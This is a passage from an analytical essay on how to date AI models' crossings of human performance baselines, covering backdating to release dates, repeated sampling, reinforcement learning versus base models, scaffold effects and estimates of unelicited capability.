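Revising the human baselines can also change the date of a past crossing. METR's January revision replaced some tasks and changed the estimated human times for 26 others. The time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, so a later model would now be credited as the first to reach five minutes. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest,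 so later measurements could change the dates for recent models too.

The medical date could move the other way. If doctors took MedQA and averaged 64%, as users of a commercial question bank did on similar questions, Flan-PaLM would be the first model to have crossed that baseline, in December 2022. A crossing is still valid if the human baseline was measured later, but a record should give the dates of both the human test and the AI test.

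### What existing records do

AI Impacts dates a milestone by the earliest good evidence it can find, and gives a bound where the evidence is poor. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts AI's arrival at beginner level before 1987. That bound relies on later guesses by a Go programmer and a Go website, because early programs did not play in tournaments and had no ratings. The paper puts AI's arrival at the top of the human range in 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that May, and by October a newer version was beating the May version in 89 of 100 games.

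Grace reasons that if the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the October version would beat him more than half the time. This assumes that results against one opponent predict results against another, which is reasonable here but not certain. The crossing then took more than 30 years, with no exact figure because the start date is only the latest possible one. The convention tends to date a crossing to a famous match, some time after the ability appeared. A delay of several months hardly matters over 30 years but would matter a great deal in the medical case.

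Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives each model in its database one "publication date", which may be the date of publication, announcement or release. The database includes models that the public has never been able to use, so its dates are a poor guide to public access. When Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th. When it knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which can be up to six months from the true date.

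For trends in ability, Epoch and METR normally use release dates and count a model as a new leader only if it beats every earlier release. METR's published series covers public models, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the series is not a complete record of the most capable ones, because METR has limited staff and skips some releases. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also evaluates public models. Leaving out internal models and skipped releases makes crossings look later than they were.

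Release dates can also make crossings look early, because the score may come from a method that didn't exist at release. METR tested the oldest models in its study years after they came out, with prompts written for the study. Ho and colleagues include scores from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. Plotting such scores by release date backdates any gain from a newer method, and readers often aren't told.

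This effect can be large. When METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks in its old and new testing systems, the model's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old system and 6.0 in the new. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, the difference equals about four months of progress. The horizons are uncertain, though METR found that GPT-4o's higher scores in the old system were statistically significant.

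The delay between training and release distorts the intervals between crossings only if it changes, because a constant delay would move every crossing by the same amount. Suppose two models finish training 12 months apart, and the developer releases the first after seven months and the second after one. Their releases are six months apart, so progress looks twice as fast as it was.

### One date or an interval

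A single date has advantages when many models are involved. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains that METR estimates its rate of progress by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. That calculation requires one date per model. Anyone can check a release date, whereas only the developer may know when training ended. An interval also lets a writer pick whichever end suits an argument.

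How release dates are handled may not matter much for long trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways. One included only major numbered models, and another filled in the days between releases so that frequent releases would not by themselves look like faster progress. The main finding, that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, held for all four versions of the data. But every version used release dates, so the finding might not hold with dates of training or discovery.

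An interval between two named events dates an individual crossing better than a single event does. The interval should start with the first event that made the crossing possible and end with the first that proves it happened. These are usually the end of training and the publication of the result. If the end of training is unknown, or the question is about public access, the interval can start with public release. The report should also name the model version, the elicitation method and the human baseline.

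For GPT-4, a careful version would be: "GPT-4 with Medprompt passed the 87% reference score on MedQA between the end of its initial training in August 2022 and the publication of Medprompt in November 2023." If the question is what the public could do, the interval starts in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. If a table has room for only one date, November 2023 is the safest, because Microsoft had demonstrated the score by then. A chart of model releases should use March 2023, with a note that the method came later.

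## Deciding whether to backdate a crossing to the underlying model

Backdating GPT-4's medical crossing to its release means claiming that the model could beat the 87% line in March 2023, eight months before Microsoft published Medprompt. The argument is that Medprompt required no change to the model, so anyone who had sent its prompts to GPT-4 in March would have got much the same score as Microsoft did in November, provided OpenAI had not altered the weights in between.

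This argument is most convincing when the method is very simple. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) tested text-davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, with "Let's think step by step" added before each answer. Adding the phrase raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic word problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. The phrase contains no arithmetic and is the same for every question, so the skill must have come from the model.

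Matuschak argues in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that safety tests before release may miss abilities that matter. The best-known paper on chain of thought appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so it took that long to discover that a publicly released model was much more capable than people had thought. However, Kojima's scores can't be backdated to 2020, because they came from text-davinci-002, which had different weights from the original GPT-3.

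### What the method contributes

Backdating only makes sense with some limit on what the method may contribute. Unchanged weights are not enough to justify it, because a prompt that contains the answer key also leaves the weights unchanged.

People can contribute a lot to a model's result without noticing. In *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, an early user describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by repeatedly taking off the first item. The user asked leading questions until GPT-3 had described the steps, then ran one copy to return the first item and another to keep the running total. GPT-3 carried out each step, but the user divided up the task, handled mistakes and passed results between the copies. The user nearly gave up several times while looking for the right prompts.

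Fine-tuning can also transfer ability from another model, as *s1* may have done by training on Gemini's solutions. A crossing that depends on such data can't predate the model that supplied it.

Another objection to backdating is that people can't use an ability until somebody knows how to elicit it. Chess offers a parallel, with old hardware in place of old model weights. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that the modern chess program Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC. The date is approximate because the experiment simulated slower machines by limiting how many positions the program could search. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, adds that Stockfish would have been stronger than Kasparov on a typical 1997 PC. Yet nobody says that computers overtook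 the world champion in 1994, because Stockfish did not exist then.

The parallel is imperfect because a PC without a chess program contains no chess skill, whereas a language model's weights already contain much of what a good prompt brings out. It is also hard to show that nobody knew a method. Hobbyists were prompting GPT-3 to work through problems step by step before chain of thought became widely known, and people still disagree about whether the delay held up progress. The objection matters more for economic effects than for misuse, because misuse requires only one person to know the prompt.

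### Llama 2 and 256 tries

*Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the boldest claims of hidden ability. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in July 2023, on about 7,500 training examples for each of two mathematics tests. They then sampled 256 answers to every question. The GPT-4 scores come from OpenAI's original report.

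| Test | Llama 2 7B, one answer | Llama 2 7B, at least one of 256 correct | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.5% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| MATH | 7.9% | 72.0% | 42.5% |

Hendrycks and colleagues tested six university students on MATH. A score of 72% is higher than three of the students' scores, while 7.9% is far below all six. This model therefore outscored some of the students only if it is allowed 256 tries and an answer key.

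Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. That figure describes the model together with an answer key, which is needed to pick out the correct answer. The model alone still gets the question wrong 98% of the time when it answers once. About five of the 256 answers will be right, and a majority vote will miss them if any single wrong answer comes up more often.

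Li and colleagues' results also show that Llama 2's ability was uneven across MATH questions. With a 7.9% chance on every question, it would have solved practically all of them given 256 tries at each. It solved 72%, so its chance on many of the others must have been well below 1%.

There is some evidence that the successes were more than luck. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on up to 960,000 questions and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo. As the training data grew, the share of problems the 70B model solved within 256 tries hardly changed, while its share of correct answers rose sharply. They conclude that training made the model more reliable but didn't enable it to solve many new problems. For the 7B model, they estimate that the accuracy of a single reasoning step on GSM8K rose from 78.9% to 94.2%. On a four-step problem, that would raise the chance of a correct answer from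 about 39% to 79%.

That account is plausible, but an exam largely measures reliability. A student who gets one step in five wrong hasn't mastered the subject, even if they sometimes reach a correct solution. The training was also far from light. The 7B model needed 480,000 examples to reach 40.6% on MATH with a single answer, about level with the weakest of the six students. GPT-4 Turbo also came out four months after Llama 2.

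### Repeated sampling with and without a checker

If any number of tries is allowed, backdating becomes trivial. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually solve every problem. Some tests can be solved this way without a model. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that printed random numbers in that range would hit the right one within 10,000 tries more than 99.99% of the time.

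Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from a range of models. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, solved 0.27% of MATH problems on one try and 57% within 10,000 tries, which is above the weakest student's score. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of a set of programming contest problems within 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Another likely reason is that a model can guess a short number by chance, but not a working program.

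Luck matters less for stronger models. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the right answer on GSM8K and found more than 90% of them sound. Even on problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its tries, 11 of 15 chains were sound, and three of the four unsound ones came from a single problem whose answer key was wrong.

Picking out correct answers is harder than generating them. Between 100 and 10,000 tries on MATH, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues also tried to choose the answer without a key, by majority vote and with a second model trained to score answers. The biggest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A user without a key in 2024 could therefore have reached about 41%, but not 98%.

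In programming, the user may already have tests that check a solution. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. At the prices Brown and colleagues give, 250 attempts would have cost about $1.80 per fault. Chen and colleagues had described repeated sampling for code in 2021, so a programmer with suitable tests could have got this result as soon as the model came out. However, the benchmark's own tests were used to select the correct attempts, and a programmer facing a new fault may have no test that detects it. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the problems had unreliable tests.

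A checker's help can be measured in bits. Picking one answer out of 256 supplies up to log₂ 256 = 8 bits per question, and a three-digit answer contains only about 10 bits. With 10,000 tries, the limit is about 13 bits, which is more than enough to specify the answer. An answer key gives new help on every question, whereas the phrase "Let's think step by step" is chosen once and used for all of them. Software tests also give new help each time, but programmers ordinarily use them in their work.

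### Later methods on older models

The best evidence for backdating comes from a method that uses no checker at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether a cleverer way of choosing words could match reinforcement learning without changing the weights. Their procedure builds an answer in blocks:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. A program picks a random point in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
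3. The program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the old and new versions as a whole. It tends to keep the more probable one, after correcting for how likely the model was to propose each.
4. After a set number of rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

Karan and Du's method favours answers that are probable as a whole, which is different from choosing the most probable word at each point. Suppose a model gives one complete solution a probability of 40%, and gives 20% each to three others that all begin with a different word from the first. The word shared by the three is the more probable first word, at 60% against 40%. The method raises the probability of each complete solution to a power before adding them up. With a power of 2, the shared word scores 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 and the first word of the single solution scores 0.4² = 0.16, so the method favours the single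 solution.

Karan and Du's sampling method nearly matched reinforcement learning on competition mathematics across three small models, two of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and sometimes beat it on programming. It used no training data, answer key or later model, and its core algorithm dates from 1953. The Qwen2.5 models had therefore contained much of this ability to solve problems in one try since their release in 2024, although ordinary sampling did not reveal it. The method needs extra computing for every answer and access to the model's word probabilities. Karan and Du compared it with reinforcement learning but not with people.

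Other abilities do arrive with a new model. *LIMO* also applied its fine-tuning to Qwen1.5-32B, an older Alibaba model with the same design and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B. The older model scored 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer one. The main difference was the newer model's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. Its score therefore can't justify backdating a crossing to Qwen1.5-32B. Another fine-tuning dataset might have raised the older model's score more, since *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that different sets of reasoning examples can give the same base model very different scores. But a gap of 47 points makes it unlikely that the two models had the same hidden ability.

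Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this question across about 7,000 models and six tests in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of models fall below after fine-tuning and other further training. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

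On four of the tests, which cover academic knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the predicted share. On the hardest MATH problems, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than predicted. Models straight from pretraining were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but far below it on MATH. A large late gain on an old model is therefore more believable in mathematics than in factual knowledge.

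The boundary can't date a crossing for any particular model, because it groups models by compute, and newer models may have had better data for the same compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% for models with 13 billion parameters between the earliest and latest dates in their data. But they found little improvement among smaller training runs at a fixed amount of compute. Much of the rise probably came from longer or better pretraining, which no prompt could have added to the older models.

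### How far to backdate

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training. The ability must also hold up under small changes in wording, which rules out a success that depends on one lucky prompt. This definition is useful, but it doesn't distinguish a five-word prompt from a month of prompt engineering. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's chance of success, using a lower threshold below which a correct answer is practically impossible and an upper one above which the model is reliable. Llama 2's 2% success rate falls between the two, so calling the ability either present or absent loses information.

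A graded answer works better. The earliest defensible date for a crossing is the latest of four dates:

- when the model became available
- when the method became known
- when the method became affordable for the task
- when any other models or data that the method relies on became available.

If the method came later than the model, a report can still say that the ability was latent from the model's release, as long as it states the effort needed to reach that ability. This effort includes the number of tries, the examples, computing and any checker used, and the hours people spent finding the method. The table applies this rule to the main cases, whether or not they passed a human baseline.

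| Result | Help the method needed | Earliest defensible date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 56% on SWE-bench Lite | 250 tries and working tests, about $1.80 per fault | The model's release, for users with such tests |
| Llama 2 7B, 72% on MATH | 256 tries and the answer key | None, because the key does part of the work |
| Llama 2 7B, 40.6% on MATH | 480,000 examples from GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo came out |
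| Qwen2.5 with Karan and Du's sampling | Extra computing for each answer | October 2025, though latent from 2024 |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt, 90.2% on MedQA | Five calls per question and about 10,000 solved training questions | November 2023, though probably latent from March 2023 |

GPT-4 is the most borderline case, because worked examples, chain of thought and voting were all public before its release. Judging by Microsoft's tests, those methods, with explanations written by experts, would probably have brought it to about 86%, just short of the 87% line. It passed that line mainly because Microsoft had it write its own worked examples. Another team could have thought of that in March, so the ability was not deeply hidden, but there is no evidence that anyone had.

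A single unusually high score is a poor reason to backdate a crossing. Zhang and colleagues mention that one fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best version of the same model scored 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a broadly useful method, while an isolated high score may come from leaked questions or tuning to the test.

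## Checking whether reasoning models have absorbed the gains from prompting

Reasoning models write out their working without being told to, so a prompt that once moved a model past the human baseline by asking for this may now add nothing. One hypothesis is that prompting in general is losing its effect because reinforcement learning, by rewarding correct answers, trains models to do unasked what once took clever prompts. If so, prompting should rarely move new models past a human baseline, because they will show most of their ability on the first test with a plain prompt.

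If the hypothesis is right, prompts should improve newer models less than they improved older ones. Reinforcement learning should also add few new abilities, so a model from before that training should solve nearly every problem the trained version solves, if allowed enough tries.

### Prompts on newer models

In *From Medprompt to o1*, Microsoft researchers Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) compared o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4 using Medprompt, their earlier combination of worked examples, written reasoning and voting. Given only the question, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. On 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, the scores were 98.2% and 92.7%. Japan held that exam after o1-preview's training data ended, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain the lead.

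Those scores compare two models, so they don't show whether prompting still works on the newer one. To test that, Nori and colleagues tried several prompts on o1-preview, running each one three times. Worked examples are part of Medprompt, but giving the model five of them significantly lowered its MedQA score. A fuller description of the task helped slightly, and telling the model to reason for longer helped more. Voting over several answers with the options shuffled each time, which is also part of Medprompt, raised the score on every benchmark.

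Nori and colleagues also write that the original Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. That would explain why simple prompts scored higher in November than in March. Medprompt's 6.3-point gain over a prompt with five random examples would have taken the March model from 81.4% to 87.7%, too close to the 87% line to count as a clear crossing. The paper's labels are not fully reliable, because one table also gives the name GPT-4 Turbo to a score from March 2023, but this evidence still weakens the case for backdating GPT-4's medical crossing to March.

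*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports that a prompt can go from helpful to harmful as models improve. Khan tested three prompts on GSM8K's grade-school math problems: the bare question, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and "Sculpting", which added strict rules such as using only the numbers given and no outside common sense. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with the rules and 93% with the plain step-by-step prompt. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% without them. Khan found that the rules made GPT-5 too literal. For example, it misread "two times older", which the problem used to mean twice as old.

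This is weak evidence. Khan ran each prompt once, and GPT-4o's advantage is only four problems. GPT-5 got exactly 1,238 problems right both with the bare question and with the rules, which is an odd coincidence. The model identifier in the paper is also dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

Even at face value, Khan's scores don't show that asking for step-by-step reasoning has stopped working. A prompt can add fewer points to a newer model because the model has fewer errors left to fix. Medprompt removed about half of GPT-4's errors on MedQA, which raised its score by 11 points. Removing half of o1-preview's errors would add only two points, and some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key rather than the model's. It therefore helps to compare the share of errors that a prompt removes.

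The table does this for Khan's step-by-step prompt and for a prompt from *Humains-Junior*, a company paper by Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025). Their prompt told models to look for gaps and conflicts in a document before answering questions about it. They tested it on FACTS Grounding, which measures whether answers stick to the document.

| Model and test | Plain prompt | Better prompt | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
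|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GSM8K | 86.0% | 91.0% | 5.0 | 36% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 88.0% | 93.0% | 5.0 | 42% |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 94.0% | 96.4% | 2.4 | 39% |
| GPT-4o, FACTS | 78.0% | 85.3% | 7.3 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, FACTS | 88.3% | 93.3% | 5.0 | 43% |

Yaron and colleagues report a gain of 11.8 points for GPT-4o, but they seem to have calculated it using a baseline from a larger set of questions. The table uses GPT-4o's baseline on the same 100 questions.

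Prompting adds fewer points as models improve, but the share of errors it removes does not fall. Four of the five rows use 100 questions each, so a modest decline in that share could easily have gone unnoticed. A crossing depends on the number of points gained, so prompting will cause few crossings on tests that models have nearly mastered, but it could still cause them on hard tests.

### What models could reach before reinforcement learning

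Researchers test what reinforcement learning adds by comparing a trained model with its base model, the version straight from pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues did this for several families of open models, using pass@k with large k, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). If the training had taught a model to solve new kinds of problem, the model should stay ahead of its base model however many tries both got.

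Instead, the base models caught up with the trained ones and usually overtook them. The table shows scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B over the course of training on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. The model was tested on problems held out of the training and on 500 problems from the separate MATH benchmark.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, one try | Omni-MATH, any of 256 tries | MATH, one try | MATH, any of 256 tries |
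|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's one-try score on Omni-MATH, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell by five percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, a version of the same model trained by another group solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved those 19 and four more.

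With so many tries, a model could reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the base model could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but somewhat narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every value of k, which supports the suspicion that small fine-tuning sets such as *s1* taught their models something.

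These results fit the absorption hypothesis, but they don't show that a prompt could have produced the same gain. The base model got 69.1% with 256 tries and an answer key, and nobody has a prompt that raises its one-try score from 10% to 28%.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, November 2026), a small study, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. The model's one-try score on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the pass@256 result as proof that the model had the knowledge before this training. The high starting score does suggest that, but the rise is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues usually found, and could mean that the model learned to solve a few new problems. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity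 could detect planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at every stage, so the training does not seem to have improved the model's internal ability to distinguish mistakes from correct reasoning.

### Three replies

The experiments may have stopped too early. Liu and colleagues suggested in 2025 that earlier studies had trained on a single subject and for too few steps for real exploration to begin, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Liu's team reported new patterns of reasoning after training, but also a loss in pass@k. More steps alone are not enough, since they lowered pass@256 in the table above. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would eventually overtake the base model.

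Wen and colleagues raise a different objection, that pass@k credits right answers reached by bad reasoning. They counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used a smaller reasoning model to judge the reasoning. By that measure, a trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

They also explain how rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones do so 20% of the time. The average attempt then succeeds

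0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%

of the time. The usual training method reinforces attempts that do better than the average for their group and discourages those that do worse. Sound attempts beat the average by 49 points and unsound ones fall 21 short, so training favours sound reasoning although the program that gives the rewards never examines it.

How well this answers Yue and colleagues depends on how the judge treats skipped steps. Base models often skip steps, and a judge that requires complete reasoning may reject a solution whose idea is right. Human readers had found sound reasoning for most of the hard problems that Yue's base models solved. The stricter measure shows that trained models produce complete, correct solutions more often, but it is weaker evidence that the base model lacked the ability to solve the problems.

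The third reply is that a fall in total coverage can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Their explanation starts from how training works. The model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If its chance of success is one in eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 tries is

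1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶,

which is 1 to more than a dozen decimal places. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied, and so cost it solutions elsewhere. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the average one-try score on two benchmarks rose by 0.4 points while pass@256 fell by 4.6.

Chen and colleagues then focused the training on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, while standard training lowered it to 46.7%. The gain was three problems out of 30, and on two other difficult benchmarks the new method only matched the base model or beat it by 0.2 points.

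It is also unclear whether the "unsolvable" problems were beyond the base model. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 tries about 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* shows how such a problem can become solvable without any new skill, because gains on each step multiply, as they did for Llama 2. On a ten-step problem, raising the accuracy of each step from 50% to 90% raises the chance of a full solution from 0.1% to 35%. In a test of 256 tries, this would probably look like a new ability, although the model could already do each step half the time.

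The dispute is therefore partly about how rare success can be before it counts as no ability. On small open models, reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common. It is unknown whether the same holds for the far larger training runs behind the leading models, because outsiders can't get the base models to compare.

### Recovering the gain without training

If reinforcement learning mainly elicits ability that the base model already has, a better way of using the base model should produce much of the same gain. Karan and Du's sampling method, which favours answers to which the model assigns a high overall probability, seemed to achieve this. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

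Karan and Du's method did less well in a harder test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three other base models. On 500 MATH problems, it added about 2 to 4 points, while reinforcement learning added about 13. On AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain, and more answers broke off without a result or became repetitive. The share of reinforcement learning's gain that sampling can recover seems to depend on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

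Zhang and colleagues also looked for the token choices that made the trained model better. They ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, except at the roughly 4% of token positions where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. There, they used the trained model's choice.

| How Qwen3-4B answered | Correct on one try |
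|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning always began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain from training. Since this one-word prompt contains no mathematics, the result is strong evidence that the training had absorbed some of the gains available from prompting.

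Most of the remaining gain came from later choices, and simple rules, such as inserting words like "Wait" at fixed points, did not reproduce it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites a 2025 study by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use habits such as checking and backtracking, which base models already have. The AIME experiment fits that account. But 4% of a typical answer is about 250 tokens, all chosen by a model that had been through the training, so the experiment doesn't prove that the base model could have chosen them itself.

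The combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems with 256 tries, and the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Borrowing a few choices kept most of the gain in accuracy and avoided some of the loss in variety.

### Where scaffolds still make a difference

The evidence so far concerns short problems that a model can solve by thinking. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested longer tasks. GAIA is a set of questions that a general assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and combining what it finds. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds. In the simplest, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In another, it writes a plan and then carries it out. The third divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress.

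Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. It excludes runs affected by a software fault at one provider.

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
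| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction that stronger models would have a smaller elicitation gap held for the three Claude models on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones. Opus 4.7 scored 56% on Level 2 with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace concludes that the gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

Two features of the design limit what these results show about reasoning models. Starace turned reasoning mode off in every run, so the planning scaffolds may have supplied thinking that the models would normally do themselves. ReAct also had a different set of tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so Opus's 28-point difference can't be credited to the scaffold's structure alone. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, and Gemini's Level 2 scores with them differed by 11 points (75% and 86%), though the margins of error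 overlap.

ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence that reasoning models have not absorbed all the gains from prompting and scaffolding. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points higher with a scaffold that preserved its memory than with one that deleted observations. No amount of reasoning training could have recovered those observations.

This suggests that training can make some kinds of elicitation redundant but not others. "Let's think step by step" gives a model no information, so the prompt becomes redundant once the model reasons step by step without being asked. Memory, search and file access give a model information that is not in its weights. Training can teach it to take better notes or search at the right moment, but it still needs a place to store notes and a source to search. Nori and colleagues likewise named access to outside information as an essential way to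 improve models that no longer need intricate prompts. Voting adds more attempts rather than instructions or information, and it continued to help o1-preview.

When a new reasoning model scores low on a short, self-contained problem with a plain prompt, the score is therefore better evidence of a real limit than it was for GPT-3 or GPT-4. A low score on a long task is still weak evidence if the model was tested in only one scaffold.

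## Estimating how much ability is still unelicited

For a fixed model, overhang is the best score anyone could reach with it minus the best score anyone has yet shown:

overhang = (highest S(M, E) under any permitted method) − (highest S(M, E) under the methods tried so far).

Permitted methods exclude answer keys and unlimited tries. Nobody can try every permitted method, so the highest score a model could reach with them is unknown, and tests give only a lower bound. A model that has scored 70% can reach at least 70%, and the only certain upper bound is 100%.

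Researchers usually discover unelicited ability after the fact. If a new method adds 15 points to an old model's best score, the model had at least 15 points of unelicited ability before the method was found. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have brought out latent abilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

OpenAI and others also use "overhang" for ability that people already know how to reach but don't use. For example, a firm might use a model only to edit emails when the same model could fix the firm's software with a scaffold anyone can download. People can close that gap by adopting known methods, but closing an overhang in the sense defined here takes a discovery. A safety test can miss both kinds of ability. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold, for instance, left out memory features that OpenAI's customers already had, so known methods could have elicited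 much of the ability it missed on ARC-AGI-3.

### Converting gains into training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten extra points on a history quiz. Davidson and colleagues tried to solve this in 2023 by converting both into compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and a new prompt or tool raises its score to p*. If a model without that help would need training compute C′ to score p*, then

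CEG = C′ / C.

One of the paper's examples is grade-school mathematics. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to rate solutions, picked the one to submit. This system outscored a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters that didn't use this method. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute, so the CEG was more than 26. Fine-tuning the rating model took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before.

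Where no larger model gives a direct match, Davidson and colleagues assume that the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. If multiplying compute by k adds s points, a gain of g points has

CEG = k^(g/s).

In another mathematics experiment, 200 times the compute added 20 points. Training the rating model to check every step, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points. The CEG was therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8.

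The same formula can produce absurd results. If 200 times the compute had added only 5 points, the same 8-point gain would have had a CEG of about 4,800. A huge CEG can mean that a method works very well or that extra training hardly helps on that test.

| Method | Test | Estimated CEG |
|---|---|---|
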